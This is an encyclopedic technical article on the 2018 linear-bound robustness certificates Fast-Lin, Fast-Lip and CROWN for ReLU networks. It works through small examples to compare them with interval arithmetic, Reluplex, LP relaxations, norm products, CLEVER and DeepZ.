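# Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN, the 2018 linear-bound robustness certificates for neural networks

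## What a robustness certificate is and what was available in early 2018

Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN are algorithms for proving that a neural network keeps its classification of a given input under every perturbation below a computed size. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, and *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) followed with CROWN. A proof can show, for example, that a network still classifies a particular image as a 7 as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.02. It does not show that the image is really a 7, or how the network behaves on other images.

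Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person hardly sees the change, but enough that the network misclassifies them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named them and reported finding them for every image and every network tried. One of the networks had two hidden layers of 100 units and classified 784-pixel images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, so testing with random noise alone would not have revealed the problem.

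### The classifier, the ball and the margin

A ReLU classifier is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result y through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(y, 0). The last layer omits the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. In the 2018 papers, 3 × [1024] means a fully connected network of three layers with 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer.

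The allowed perturbations form a ball of radius ε around the input, and the ball's shape depends on the norm used to measure them. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any pixel, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Radii in different norms are not comparable. For example, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around an MNIST image contains an image in which all 784 pixels differ by 0.1, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ1 norm of 78.4.

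Linear functions are easy to bound over any of these balls, because w·x can change by at most ε times the dual norm of w. The dual norm is the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ ball, the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 ball, and the ℓ∞ norm for an ℓ1 ball. All three algorithms ultimately rely on this calculation.

Let c be the class that the network predicts for the original input, and let j be a rival class. The margin at an input x is g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x), where f_c and f_j are the scores of the two classes. As long as g(x) is positive, the network does not switch from c to j. Targeted robustness concerns one chosen rival and untargeted robustness concerns all of them, so the untargeted radius is the smallest of the targeted radii.

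The minimum adversarial distortion, or exact radius, is the size of the smallest change that alters the decision. Szegedy and colleagues had already framed finding it as an optimisation problem, but they judged the exact solution hard to compute and used an approximate optimiser. Any method of that kind is an attack, and it gives an upper bound on the exact radius. For example, an adversarial example at distance 0.15 proves that the exact radius is at most 0.15. The attack may have missed a closer one, and failing to find any does not prove that none exists. A certificate proves that a whole ball around the input contains no adversarial example, so the radius of that ball, the certified radius, is a lower bound. If an attack gives 0.15 and a certificate gives 0.02, the exact radius is between 0.02 and 0.15, and the gap may be due to either method.

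These definitions follow *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the CLEVER score described below. One inequality in the paper's formal definition of an upper bound is reversed; the adversarial example should lie at or within the stated distance. Szegedy and colleagues also required the altered image's pixels to stay between 0 and 1, a condition the ball does not impose. A certificate is still valid without it, because a proof that covers the whole ball also covers the legal images in it.

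### Pre-activation bounds and interval arithmetic

Most methods for certifying a ReLU network start by bounding the input to each neuron. These pre-activation bounds are numbers l and u that enclose the neuron's input y for every perturbation in the ball. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and outputs y. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and outputs 0. If l < 0 < u, it is unstable, meaning some perturbations may switch it on and others off.

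Only the unstable neurons make certification hard. Without them, the network is a linear function throughout the ball, and the dual-norm calculation gives the exact minimum of the margin. Widening the ball widens the bounds and tends to make more neurons unstable. Loose bounds can also cause a neuron to be classified as unstable when it never switches, which makes the result less precise but leaves the proof valid.

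Interval arithmetic gets such bounds with the least computation. It passes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron forward through the layers. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative weight, and the upper bound uses the opposite choices. The ReLU then turns [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The method takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

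A network with one input and two neurons shows the weakness of interval arithmetic. Let the margin be ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1), with x = 0 as the original input and |x| ≤ 1 as the ball. Both neurons are always on, so the margin is (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1 throughout the ball. Interval arithmetic puts the first term in [1, 3] and the second in [0, 2], which gives a lower bound of only 1 − 2 = −1. Reaching that bound would require x to be −1 in the first term and +1 in the second. Since no neuron is unstable, the bound is loose only because interval arithmetic ignores that both terms share x.

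Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 − 2ε on this margin for ε up to 1, so it certifies only radii below 1/2. The true margin first reaches zero at x = −2, so the exact radius is 2.

### Exact solvers

Given enough time, a complete verifier can always determine whether a ball contains an adversarial example. Running it on larger and smaller balls narrows down the exact radius at which adversarial examples first appear.

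The best-known complete verifier in early 2018 was Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which extends the simplex method, the classical algorithm for systems of linear constraints. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and searches for values that satisfy both the network's equations and the condition for a misclassification. During the search, it lets a pair of variables temporarily violate the ReLU rule, then repairs the pair. If repair does not settle a neuron, the algorithm splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The search ends with either a concrete counterexample or a proof that none exists.

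Splitting on every neuron from the start would produce up to 2ⁿ cases for n neurons, so Reluplex splits only when needed. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

Mixed-integer programming reaches the same exactness by another encoding. It gives each unstable neuron, with input y and output z, an extra variable a that may only be 0 or 1, and imposes

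z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ y − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces z = y and setting a = 0 forces z = 0, which reproduces the ReLU exactly. A general-purpose solver then minimises the margin over all inputs in the ball and all on-off choices.

Both approaches give exact, guaranteed answers, but neither scales to large networks. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP. Particular networks can be much easier, but Reluplex could still take hours on one data point of a 300-neuron network. Weng and colleagues also proved that even approximating the exact radius is hard in the ℓ1 case.

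### The triangle relaxation

One way out is to give up exactness and keep the guarantee. Suppose the variable a in the encoding above may take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating it leaves three linear conditions on each unstable neuron:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

These form a triangle on a plot of z against y, with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u, but it also contains points that the ReLU cannot produce. For example, with l = −1 and u = 1, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 1/2 for an input of 0, where the true ReLU gives 0.

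Minimising the margin under these conditions is a linear program (LP), which solvers can handle in polynomial time. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, explained why a positive minimum is a guarantee. The relaxed problem covers every output the real network can produce, plus others, so if its minimum margin is positive, the real one is too. A negative minimum is inconclusive, because the point that attains it may not correspond to any actual input. Ehlers had used the same triangles in 2017 as one step of a larger search inside an exact solver called Planet.

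On the two-neuron example, the LP does much better than intervals. For a radius ε between 1 and 2, the neuron with input x + 1 is unstable, and the minimum of the relaxed margin is 2 − ε. The LP therefore certifies every radius below 2, which is the exact answer. Its bounds are looser on larger networks, because the slack in each triangle carries into later layers.

Solving the LP first requires the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron, and the tightest way to get them is to solve more LPs, layer by layer. An ℓ2 ball also adds a quadratic constraint, which requires a slower kind of solver. Wong and Kolter considered it intractable to solve an LP with one variable per activation for each image and each rival class, so they developed a faster method that largely coincides with Fast-Lin. The LP gives a guaranteed but usually inexact bound, and it scales further than exact solvers but not to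 networks of many thousands of neurons.

### Norm products and the CLEVER estimate

Another family of methods bounds how fast the margin can change. If the margin can fall by at most L per unit of distance, an input x0 with margin g(x0) is safe up to the radius g(x0)/L. The bound L is called a Lipschitz constant.

Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much a network can stretch the distance between two inputs by multiplying the norms of its weight matrices. The norm of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The product bounds the whole network because a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the bound more generally, for linear and convolutional layers with any activation function that does not stretch distances.

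The product is a guaranteed bound and takes almost no computation, since it is computed once for all inputs. It is also very loose, because it assumes that each layer stretches its input as much as possible and that the directions of greatest stretch line up across layers. In the two-neuron example, each of the two weight matrices has norm √2, so L = 2 and the certified radius is 1/2, although the margin does not change for |x| ≤ 1. Depth makes the problem worse. According to the analysis in *Parseval Networks* (2017), the Lipschitz constant of a network can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

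Weng and colleagues tested the norm product on MNIST, averaging over 100 test images with random rival classes. In the ℓ∞ norm, it certified a radius of 0.00263 for a 2 × [1024] network and 0.00007 for a 3 × [1024] network, while attacks found adversarial examples at 0.129 and 0.148. Attacks overstate the exact radius, but on networks small enough for Reluplex to check, the ℓ∞ attack came within about a fifth of it, so most of this gap must come from the product. The gap is relatively smaller in ℓ2, where the product certified 0.402 for two layers and 0.102 for three, while attacks succeeded at 1.878 and 2.039. Zhang and colleagues list norm products as giving no non-trivial bound, a description that is more accurate for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 than for ℓ2.

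The local Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest rate of change only within the ball, gives a tighter bound. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a certificate from it in 2017, but only for differentiable networks with one hidden layer. In the CLEVER paper, Weng and colleagues extended the theory to ReLU networks of any depth. If L is the local constant over a ball of radius R, the smaller of g(x0)/L and R is a valid certified radius.

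CLEVER cannot compute L, so it estimates it. It draws random points from the ball in batches, computes the dual norm of the margin's gradient at each point, and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This is a standard distribution for extreme values that has a finite upper end, and CLEVER uses that upper end as its estimate of L. With 500 batches of 1,024 points, it computes 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class. This was feasible on full-size ImageNet classifiers such as ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, which were far too large for any solver.

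The CLEVER score is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. A true lower bound can never exceed the distance to an adversarial example that an attack has found. In the CLEVER paper's own ℓ2 tests on Inception-v3, the score exceeded that distance for 25% of images when the target was the least likely class, and for 15% when it was the runner-up. On the other two ImageNet networks the figure was at most 4%, and in ℓ∞ it was zero throughout. Even a zero doesn't show that the scores were valid lower bounds, because a score can be below the attack's distance and still exceed the exact radius.

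Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that CLEVER can greatly overestimate robustness. He put a staircase function in front of a network, rounding each pixel to one of 255 steps per unit. The network works almost as before, but its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The gradients CLEVER samples are therefore almost always zero, and it rates the network as highly robust. Replacing each jump with a steep ramp meets the theory's formal conditions but doesn't fix the problem.

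*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2018) responded to Goodfellow with a version of CLEVER that replaces a staircase transformation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This helps users who know the transformation is there. The result is an estimate of a bound rather than a bound, so Goodfellow's basic objection still applies.

### The two papers of 2018

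Anyone who wanted a proof for a network of a few thousand neurons in early 2018 thus had only poor options. Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng, Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen, Zhao Song, Cho-Jui Hsieh, Duane Boning, Inderjit Dhillon and Luca Daniel set out to provide a lower bound that was certified, usefully far from zero, and quick to compute. They released their paper on Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip in April 2018, and it appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July.

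Fast-Lin covered only ReLU networks, but other networks, including recurrent ones, commonly use activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. Fast-Lin also used the same slope for the upper and lower bounds on each unstable ReLU, so tighter certificates were possible. Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng, Pin-Yu Chen, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Luca Daniel addressed both limitations in the CROWN paper, which they released in November 2018 and presented at NeurIPS that year.

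## Fast-Lin, which bounds each ReLU between two parallel lines

Fast-Lin certifies a radius without a solver. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines and combines the lines across layers to get a linear function of the input that is a lower bound on the margin. The dual-norm calculation then gives the lowest value of that function in the ball. If this value is positive, no input in the ball makes the network predict the rival class.

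### The two lines

Suppose a neuron's input y lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. Weng and colleagues bound its output by

(u/(u − l))·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ (u/(u − l))·(y − l).

Both lines have the slope d = u/(u − l), which is between 0 and 1 because l is negative.

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), the ends of the ReLU's graph over the range. The ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above the line between them. The lower line, d·y, passes through the origin. It is below the ReLU for positive y because d is less than 1, and for negative y because d·y is negative while the ReLU outputs 0. The lower line is therefore valid for every y, but the upper line is valid only between l and u, so the proof depends on l and u being correct.

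The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. Fast-Lin's lower line is looser than the triangle's two lower edges because it allows negative outputs. With l = −1 and u = 1, for example, the slope is 1/2, and the lower line allows an output of −1/2 at y = −1, where the true output is 0. The parallelogram between the lines has area u·|l|, twice that of the triangle. The vertical gap between the lines is u·|l|/(u − l), which is smaller than both u and |l|, so a neuron whose input range only just crosses zero adds little error.

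### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, the margin is a weighted sum of ReLUs plus a constant:

g(x) = Σ w_r·ReLU(y_r) + b,

where y_r is the input to neuron r and w_r is the weight of its output in the margin. A lower bound on g needs the smallest possible value of each term. If w_r is positive, the term is smallest when the ReLU is smallest, so Fast-Lin uses the lower line. If w_r is negative, the term is smallest when the ReLU is largest, so Fast-Lin uses the upper line. This gives

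g(x) ≥ Σ w_r·d_r·y_r − Σ* w_r·d_r·l_r + b,

where the sum Σ* covers only the unstable neurons with negative weights. Always-on neurons have d_r = 1 and always-off neurons have d_r = 0, so they add no error.

Each y_r is a linear function of x, and so is the right-hand side. Swapping the two lines gives an upper bound on g.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons. The inputs to the neurons are

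z1 = x1 + x2 − 1 and z2 = x1 − x2 + 1,

and the margin is g = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 3.1. The original input is x0 = (0, 0), where the margin is 2.1. The ball is an ℓ∞ ball, so x1 and x2 can each vary between −ε and ε.

This network is small enough to solve exactly by hand. ReLU(z1) is never below 0, and z2 is never above 1 + 2ε, so the margin is at least 2.1 − 2ε. At the corner (ε, −ε), z1 is −1 and z2 is 1 + 2ε, so the margin equals this bound. The bound is 0 at ε = 1.05, which is the exact radius.

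Now apply Fast-Lin with ε = 1. The first neuron's input ranges from −3 to 1, so its slope is 1/4. The second neuron's input ranges from −1 to 3, so its slope is 3/4. The first neuron has weight +1 in the margin and gets the lower line. The second has weight −1 and gets the upper line:

g ≥ (1/4)(x1 + x2 − 1) − (3/4)(x1 − x2 + 2) + 3.1 = −(1/2)x1 + x2 + 1.35.

In the ball, this function can fall at most 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 below 1.35, so the proven minimum is −0.15. The certificate fails, although the true minimum is 0.1.

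The entire 0.25 loss comes from the first neuron. The linear function is lowest at (1, −1), where z1 = −1. The true ReLU outputs 0 there, but the lower line gives −1/4. At the same corner, z2 is 3, the end of its range, so the upper line is exact. CROWN avoids this kind of loss by choosing the lower slope separately.

For ε up to 0.5, neither neuron can switch, and Fast-Lin gives the exact minimum, 2.1 − 2ε. Above 0.5, both neurons are unstable. Their slopes are (2ε − 1)/(4ε) and (2ε + 1)/(4ε), and the same calculation gives a proven minimum of

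1.6 − 2ε + 1/(4ε).

This reaches zero at about ε = 0.934, which is the radius Fast-Lin certifies. It is 11% smaller than the exact radius.

### Backward substitution through more layers

With more than one hidden layer, the inputs to the last hidden layer are weighted sums of the previous layer's ReLUs rather than linear functions of x. Replacing the last hidden layer's ReLUs with lines therefore leaves a weighted sum of the previous layer's ReLUs, with new weights. Fast-Lin uses backward substitution, repeating this step on each new sum until it reaches the input.

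Let W⁽ᵏ⁾ and b⁽ᵏ⁾ be the weights and biases of layer k in a network of m layers. Weng and colleagues write the procedure with four kinds of matrix:

- D⁽ᵏ⁾ is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of layer k's neurons: 1 for always on, 0 for always off and u/(u − l) for unstable. D⁽⁰⁾ is the identity matrix.
- A⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the coefficients that multiply the inputs to layer k's neurons in the bounds on the outputs. It has one row for each output, and A⁽⁰⁾ multiplies x itself.
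- T⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the corrections for the upper bound. Its entry for neuron r and output j is l_r if the neuron is unstable and its coefficient in row j of A⁽ᵏ⁾ is positive, and 0 otherwise.
- H⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the corrections for the lower bound. It follows the same rule, but for negative coefficients.

The recursion starts at the output and works backwards:

A⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ᵐ⁾D⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾, then A⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁾W⁽ᵏ⁾D⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ for k = m − 1 down to 1.

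For output j, let A_j be row j of A, and let T_j and H_j be column j of T and H. The upper and lower linear functions are

f_j^U(x) = A_j⁽⁰⁾x + b_j⁽ᵐ⁾ + Σ A_j⁽ᵏ⁾(b⁽ᵏ⁾ − T_j⁽ᵏ⁾),

f_j^L(x) = A_j⁽⁰⁾x + b_j⁽ᵐ⁾ + Σ A_j⁽ᵏ⁾(b⁽ᵏ⁾ − H_j⁽ᵏ⁾),

where the sums run over the hidden layers, k = 1 to m − 1. The subtraction of l_r is what turns d·y into the upper line d·(y − l), so T and H are nonzero exactly where Fast-Lin uses the upper line.

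The highest and lowest values over the ball follow in closed form:

γ_j^U = f_j^U(x0) + ε‖A_j⁽⁰⁾‖_q and γ_j^L = f_j^L(x0) − ε‖A_j⁽⁰⁾‖_q.

Here q denotes the dual of the norm that defines the ball, for example ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ ball. The same formula therefore covers ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, whereas the LP needs a different kind of solver for ℓ2.

In the worked example at ε = 1, the single row of A⁽¹⁾ is (1/4, −3/4), and multiplying it by the first layer's weights gives A⁽⁰⁾ = (−1/2, 1). The corrections are H = (0, −1) for the lower bound and T = (−3, 0) for the upper. The lower function, computed above, has the constant 1.35, and the upper function has 2.85. Subtracting 1.5 from the lower constant and adding 1.5 to the upper one bounds the margin between −0.15 and 4.35, while its true range is 0.1 to 3.1.

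### Why the slopes are equal

Fast-Lin gives the upper and lower lines for each neuron the same slope. The upper and lower bounds on an output therefore have the same coefficients at every layer and differ only in their constants, so Fast-Lin can compute both from one set of A matrices. If the two lines had different slopes, the bounds would need separate coefficients and separate backward passes.

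Weng and colleagues give this saving as their reason for the choice. They do not claim that the parallel lower line is the tightest available. In the worked example, a horizontal lower line for the first neuron would have been tighter, giving the exact minimum of 0.1.

Because each neuron's two lines have equal slopes, the gap between the upper and lower functions is the same for every x. It equals the sum of |A_jr⁽ᵏ⁾|·|l_r| over all unstable neurons, which shows how much each neuron contributes. In the worked example, the two neurons contribute (1/4)·3 and (3/4)·1, for a total of 1.5. Each neuron loosens the bound in proportion to its influence on the output, so an unstable neuron with a tiny coefficient adds little to the gap.

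### Bounds for the hidden layers

The slopes depend on l and u, so Fast-Lin needs pre-activation bounds for every hidden neuron before it can bound the margin. It computes them one layer at a time, starting with the first.

The inputs to the first layer's ReLUs are linear in x, so the dual-norm calculation gives their exact ranges. These ranges determine the slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU. Fast-Lin then bounds the inputs to the second layer's ReLUs by treating them as the outputs of a two-layer network and applying backward substitution. These bounds determine the second layer's slopes, and Fast-Lin repeats the process layer by layer up to the last.

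Interval arithmetic would also give valid bounds for the hidden layers with far less computation, but Fast-Lin doesn't use it because looser bounds make more neurons look unstable. Consider the earlier pair of neurons with outputs ReLU(x + 2) and ReLU(x + 1), where |x| ≤ 1, and add a neuron in the next layer whose input is their difference minus 0.5. That input is always 0.5, so the new neuron is always on. Interval arithmetic bounds the input between −1.5 and 2.5, so the neuron looks unstable. Backward substitution cancels the two copies of x and finds 0.5.

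### The margin and the binary search

To certify that class c beats a rival j, Fast-Lin bounds the margin f_c − f_j directly. It replaces the last layer's weights with a single row, the weights of c minus the weights of j, and does the same with the biases, so that the network's only output is the margin. Comparing a lower bound on f_c with an upper bound on f_j would be less precise, because the two scores may reach those bounds at different inputs.

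If the two neurons just mentioned were the scores of c and j, bounding them separately would repeat the error of interval arithmetic and give a lower bound of −1 on the margin, while the combined row gives the true value of 1. The combined row never gives a looser bound, because the norm of a difference is at most the sum of the norms, and the combined correction for unstable neurons is likewise at most the sum of the separate corrections.

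For a given ε, the algorithm computes all the bounds and checks whether the margin's lower bound is positive. There is no simple formula for the largest ε that passes this check, because changing ε changes every l, u and slope in the network. Weng and colleagues therefore find it by binary search, with at most 15 steps in their experiments.

In the worked example, a search that starts at ε = 1 fails to certify that value. It certifies 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 but not 0.9375, where the proven minimum is −0.008. Further steps converge to 0.934.

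Binary search finds the largest certifiable radius only if every smaller radius also passes the check. Wong and Kolter state, without proof, that their certificate has this property. If the property failed for some network, the search might stop at a radius below the largest certifiable one. The result would still be valid, since the algorithm returns only a radius at which it has proved the margin positive.

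Untargeted robustness requires a positive margin against every rival class. The hidden-layer bounds do not depend on the rival, so for a given ε the algorithm can reuse them and needs only one more row in the last layer for each rival. Weng and colleagues report that this hardly changes the running time. An LP, by contrast, must be solved separately for each rival.

### Cost

Bounding layer k requires a new backward pass from that layer, because the earlier passes started from other neurons and did not produce layer k's coefficients. The new pass uses the slopes of layer k − 1, so the algorithm must bound that layer first.

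Suppose each layer has n neurons and the input has about n entries. Each step of a backward pass multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications. The pass for layer k needs k − 1 such products, because it goes through every earlier layer. Over m layers this adds up to about m²/2 products, so the total running time is O(m²n³) for each ε. The last pass is much faster than the others, because the margin has only one row.

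For a seven-layer network, there are 15 full matrix products for each trial radius, and up to 225 over a search of 15 steps.

The published algorithm saves some of this work by keeping each layer's A matrices and multiplying them by W⁽ᵏ⁾D⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ to get the matrices for the next layer. This works because the two lines have equal slopes, so a neuron's slope is the same for every output row. The running time is still O(m²n³), because each layer needs one product for every earlier layer. Computing the input coefficients A⁽⁰⁾ alone would take only one product per layer, but the algorithm also needs the intermediate matrices, because their signs determine where to use the upper line.

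Weng and colleagues compare the computation per layer to that of forward propagation. It is closer to forward propagation for a batch of about n images, since a single image takes only n² multiplications per layer. Wong and Kolter, whose method has the same structure, describe this computation as the part that scales worst. They reduce it by tracking coefficients only for unstable neurons, so networks with few of them take less time. The running time is still polynomial in the size of the network, while exact solvers take exponential time in the worst case.

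### Comparison with interval arithmetic

Fast-Lin does not always beat interval arithmetic. In the worked example, interval arithmetic bounds ReLU(z1) below by 0 and ReLU(z2) above by 1 + 2ε. The resulting bound, 2.1 − 2ε, equals the true minimum, so interval arithmetic certifies the exact radius of 1.05, while Fast-Lin certifies 0.934. Interval arithmetic is exact here because the two terms reach their worst values at the same corner of the ball, so ignoring the dependence between the neurons does not loosen the bound. Fast-Lin's bound is still weakened by its loose lower line.

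Fast-Lin does better than interval arithmetic when the neurons' worst cases conflict. On the earlier network with margin ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1), interval arithmetic certifies only radii below 1/2, while Fast-Lin certifies every radius below 2, the exact robustness radius. Both kinds of bound are valid, so a program can compute both and keep the better one.

Conflicts of this sort are common in deep networks, where each neuron depends on many shared inputs. Wong and Kolter illustrated the effect on a network with two inputs, two outputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and random weights. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, the first output varied only between 1.81 and 1.85, but bounding each layer's neurons independently, as interval arithmetic does, gave a range from −11.68 to 13.47. Their linear relaxation followed the true range closely at this radius but became much looser at larger radii,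 as more neurons became unstable. Because the weights were random, the example is weak evidence about trained networks, but it shows how quickly interval errors can build up over a few layers.

### Wong and Kolter's earlier route

Wong and Kolter first posted their paper in November 2017, five months before Fast-Lin appeared, and presented it at the same conference. The proceedings version contains the same procedure as Fast-Lin for bounding each layer. If the first posting did too, Wong and Kolter derived these bounds first.

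They arrived at it from the triangle relaxation. Every linear program has a dual, a second optimisation problem built from the same data. When the original problem minimises the margin, any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a proven lower bound on that minimum, so a verifier can pick a convenient point without running a solver.

Wong and Kolter showed that computing such a point is almost the same as running the network backwards, as in training. The calculation starts from the weights of the margin and multiplies by each layer's weights in turn. At an unstable neuron, it multiplies a negative coefficient by u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line. It multiplies a positive coefficient by α, the slope of the lower line, which can be any number between 0 and 1. Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l) everywhere, which makes the two lines parallel and gives a bound that matches Fast-Lin's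 term by term.

Weng and colleagues write that the two frameworks "coincidentally produce the same procedure" for the layerwise bounds, and they refer readers to Wong and Kolter's appendix for another justification of the slope. That justification uses a second derivation of the dual, in which u/(u − l) is the largest value of α that does not add an extra penalty to the bound. This makes u/(u − l) a natural choice but not necessarily the best one. In the worked example, α = 0 gives the exact radius.

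The two papers used the bounds differently. Wong and Kolter mainly wanted to train robust networks, so they built the bound into the training objective. They also computed the largest certified radius for individual MNIST test images, so this kind of calculation was not new with Fast-Lin either. They used Newton's method, which took five or six steps per image. For correctly classified images, the radii were around 0.007 with ordinary training and 0.1 with robust training.

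### The same lines in DeepZ

A third group, Singh, Gehr and colleagues, reached the same relaxation by a different method. Their verifier DeepZ, presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (NeurIPS 2018), works forwards through the network. It describes each neuron by a centre value plus multiples of "noise symbols", unknowns that range from −1 to 1. Neurons that depend on the same input pixel share a symbol, so their common variation can cancel, as it cannot in interval arithmetic. The set of values that these expressions can take together is a zonotope.

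An unstable ReLU does not fit this form, so DeepZ encloses it between two parallel lines. It keeps the line midway between them and adds a new noise symbol to cover the distance to either side. Singh and colleagues looked for the slope λ from 0 to 1 that gives the parallelogram with the least area. When λ is below u/(u − l), the area is (1 − λ)·u·(u − l), which falls as λ rises. Above that value, the area is λ·|l|·(u − l), which rises with λ, so the minimum is at λ = u/(u − l), the slope in Fast-Lin.

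This gives the slope a geometric justification that the Fast-Lin paper lacks. The justification applies only to pairs of parallel lines, and minimizing the area between the lines for one neuron does not guarantee the best bound on the margin.

In exact arithmetic, DeepZ and Fast-Lin give identical bounds for ℓ∞ balls. In the worked example at ε = 1, the inputs are x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, where e1 and e2 are noise symbols, and the two unstable ReLUs add the symbols e3 and e4. The margin becomes

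2.1 − (1/2)e1 + e2 + (3/8)e3 − (3/8)e4.

Its lowest value is 2.1 − 2.25 = −0.15, as before. The two values agree in general because the coefficient of each new symbol is half of that neuron's contribution to the gap between Fast-Lin's upper and lower functions.

Consistent with this, Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ and Fast-Lin had the same precision on the first 100 MNIST test images, using a fully connected network with 610 hidden neurons. DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster, but part of the difference may come from the implementation, since its core routines were in C and Weng and colleagues wrote Fast-Lin in Python.

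Singh and colleagues also point out that Fast-Lin is not sound under floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of almost every operation. Fast-Lin does not account for the accumulated rounding errors, so it could compute a positive lower bound on the margin when the true bound is slightly negative. DeepZ rounds lower values down and upper values up, and adds terms for the remaining errors, so its certificates remain valid despite rounding. Fast-Lin's mathematical proof is correct, but the program's output is a strict guarantee only if the bound on the margin exceeds the rounding error.

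DeepZ's paper came out after Fast-Lin's and uses Fast-Lin as a baseline, so it does not affect the question of priority. An earlier zonotope verifier, AI2, used a more general approximation for ReLUs, which was slower and less precise in the same experiment.

### What was new in Fast-Lin

Fast-Lin's main theoretical novelty is a simpler derivation of the bounds. The derivation uses only the two lines, the signs of the weights and the dual norm, with no linear program or duality. It produces explicit linear functions above and below each output, so a reader can check each step directly. Because it uses no property of the ReLU beyond the two lines, it was a convenient starting point for CROWN's extension to other activation functions.

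The same paper also introduced Fast-Lip and proved that even approximating the exact radius is hard in the ℓ1 case. Its other new contributions are mainly experimental. Wong and Kolter mention that their bound extends to other norms by changing the dual norm, but they tested only ℓ∞. Weng and colleagues measured certified radii in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, mostly on networks with ordinary training, and compared them with LP bounds and, on the smallest networks, with exact radii from Reluplex.

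Weng and colleagues also worked at a larger scale, with a 6 × [2048] network that has 10,240 hidden neurons. They described networks of this size as the largest to date with a non-trivial guarantee. Wong and Kolter had made a similar claim for convolutional networks with roughly 5,000 hidden neurons. The sizes are not fully comparable, because a convolutional layer has far fewer connections per neuron than a fully connected one. Wong and Kolter's method already handled convolutional layers, which Weng and colleagues left for future work. Later in 2018, Singh and colleagues verified a convolutional network with 88,500 hidden neurons, after training it for robustness.

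## Fast-Lip, which bounds how fast the margin can change

Fast-Lip, the other algorithm in Weng and colleagues' paper, starts from the exact margin at the original input and bounds how quickly the margin can fall as the input moves away. It relies on the guarantee behind CLEVER, which holds for any upper bound L on the local Lipschitz constant in the ball of radius ε. The certified radius is

min(g(x0)/L, ε).

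CLEVER only estimates L from sampled gradients. Fast-Lip computes an upper bound on L, so its radius is a certificate. The overview *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) draws the same distinction.

The certified radius must be capped at ε because L bounds the margin's rate of change only inside the ball of radius ε. Suppose the margin is 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.1), with x0 = 0 and ε = 0.1. The neuron is off throughout the ball, so the margin is constant there, L = 0 and g(x0)/L is infinite. But the margin reaches zero at x = 0.2. The cap reduces the certified radius to 0.1, which is correct.

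A larger ball raises the cap but can also raise L, because more neurons become unstable. Weng and colleagues therefore search over ε for Fast-Lip too, with the same limit of 15 steps.

### Bounding each gradient component

Once the on-off state of every ReLU is known, the network is linear and its gradient is a product of matrices:

∇g(x) = w Λ⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾W⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ ⋯ Λ⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾.

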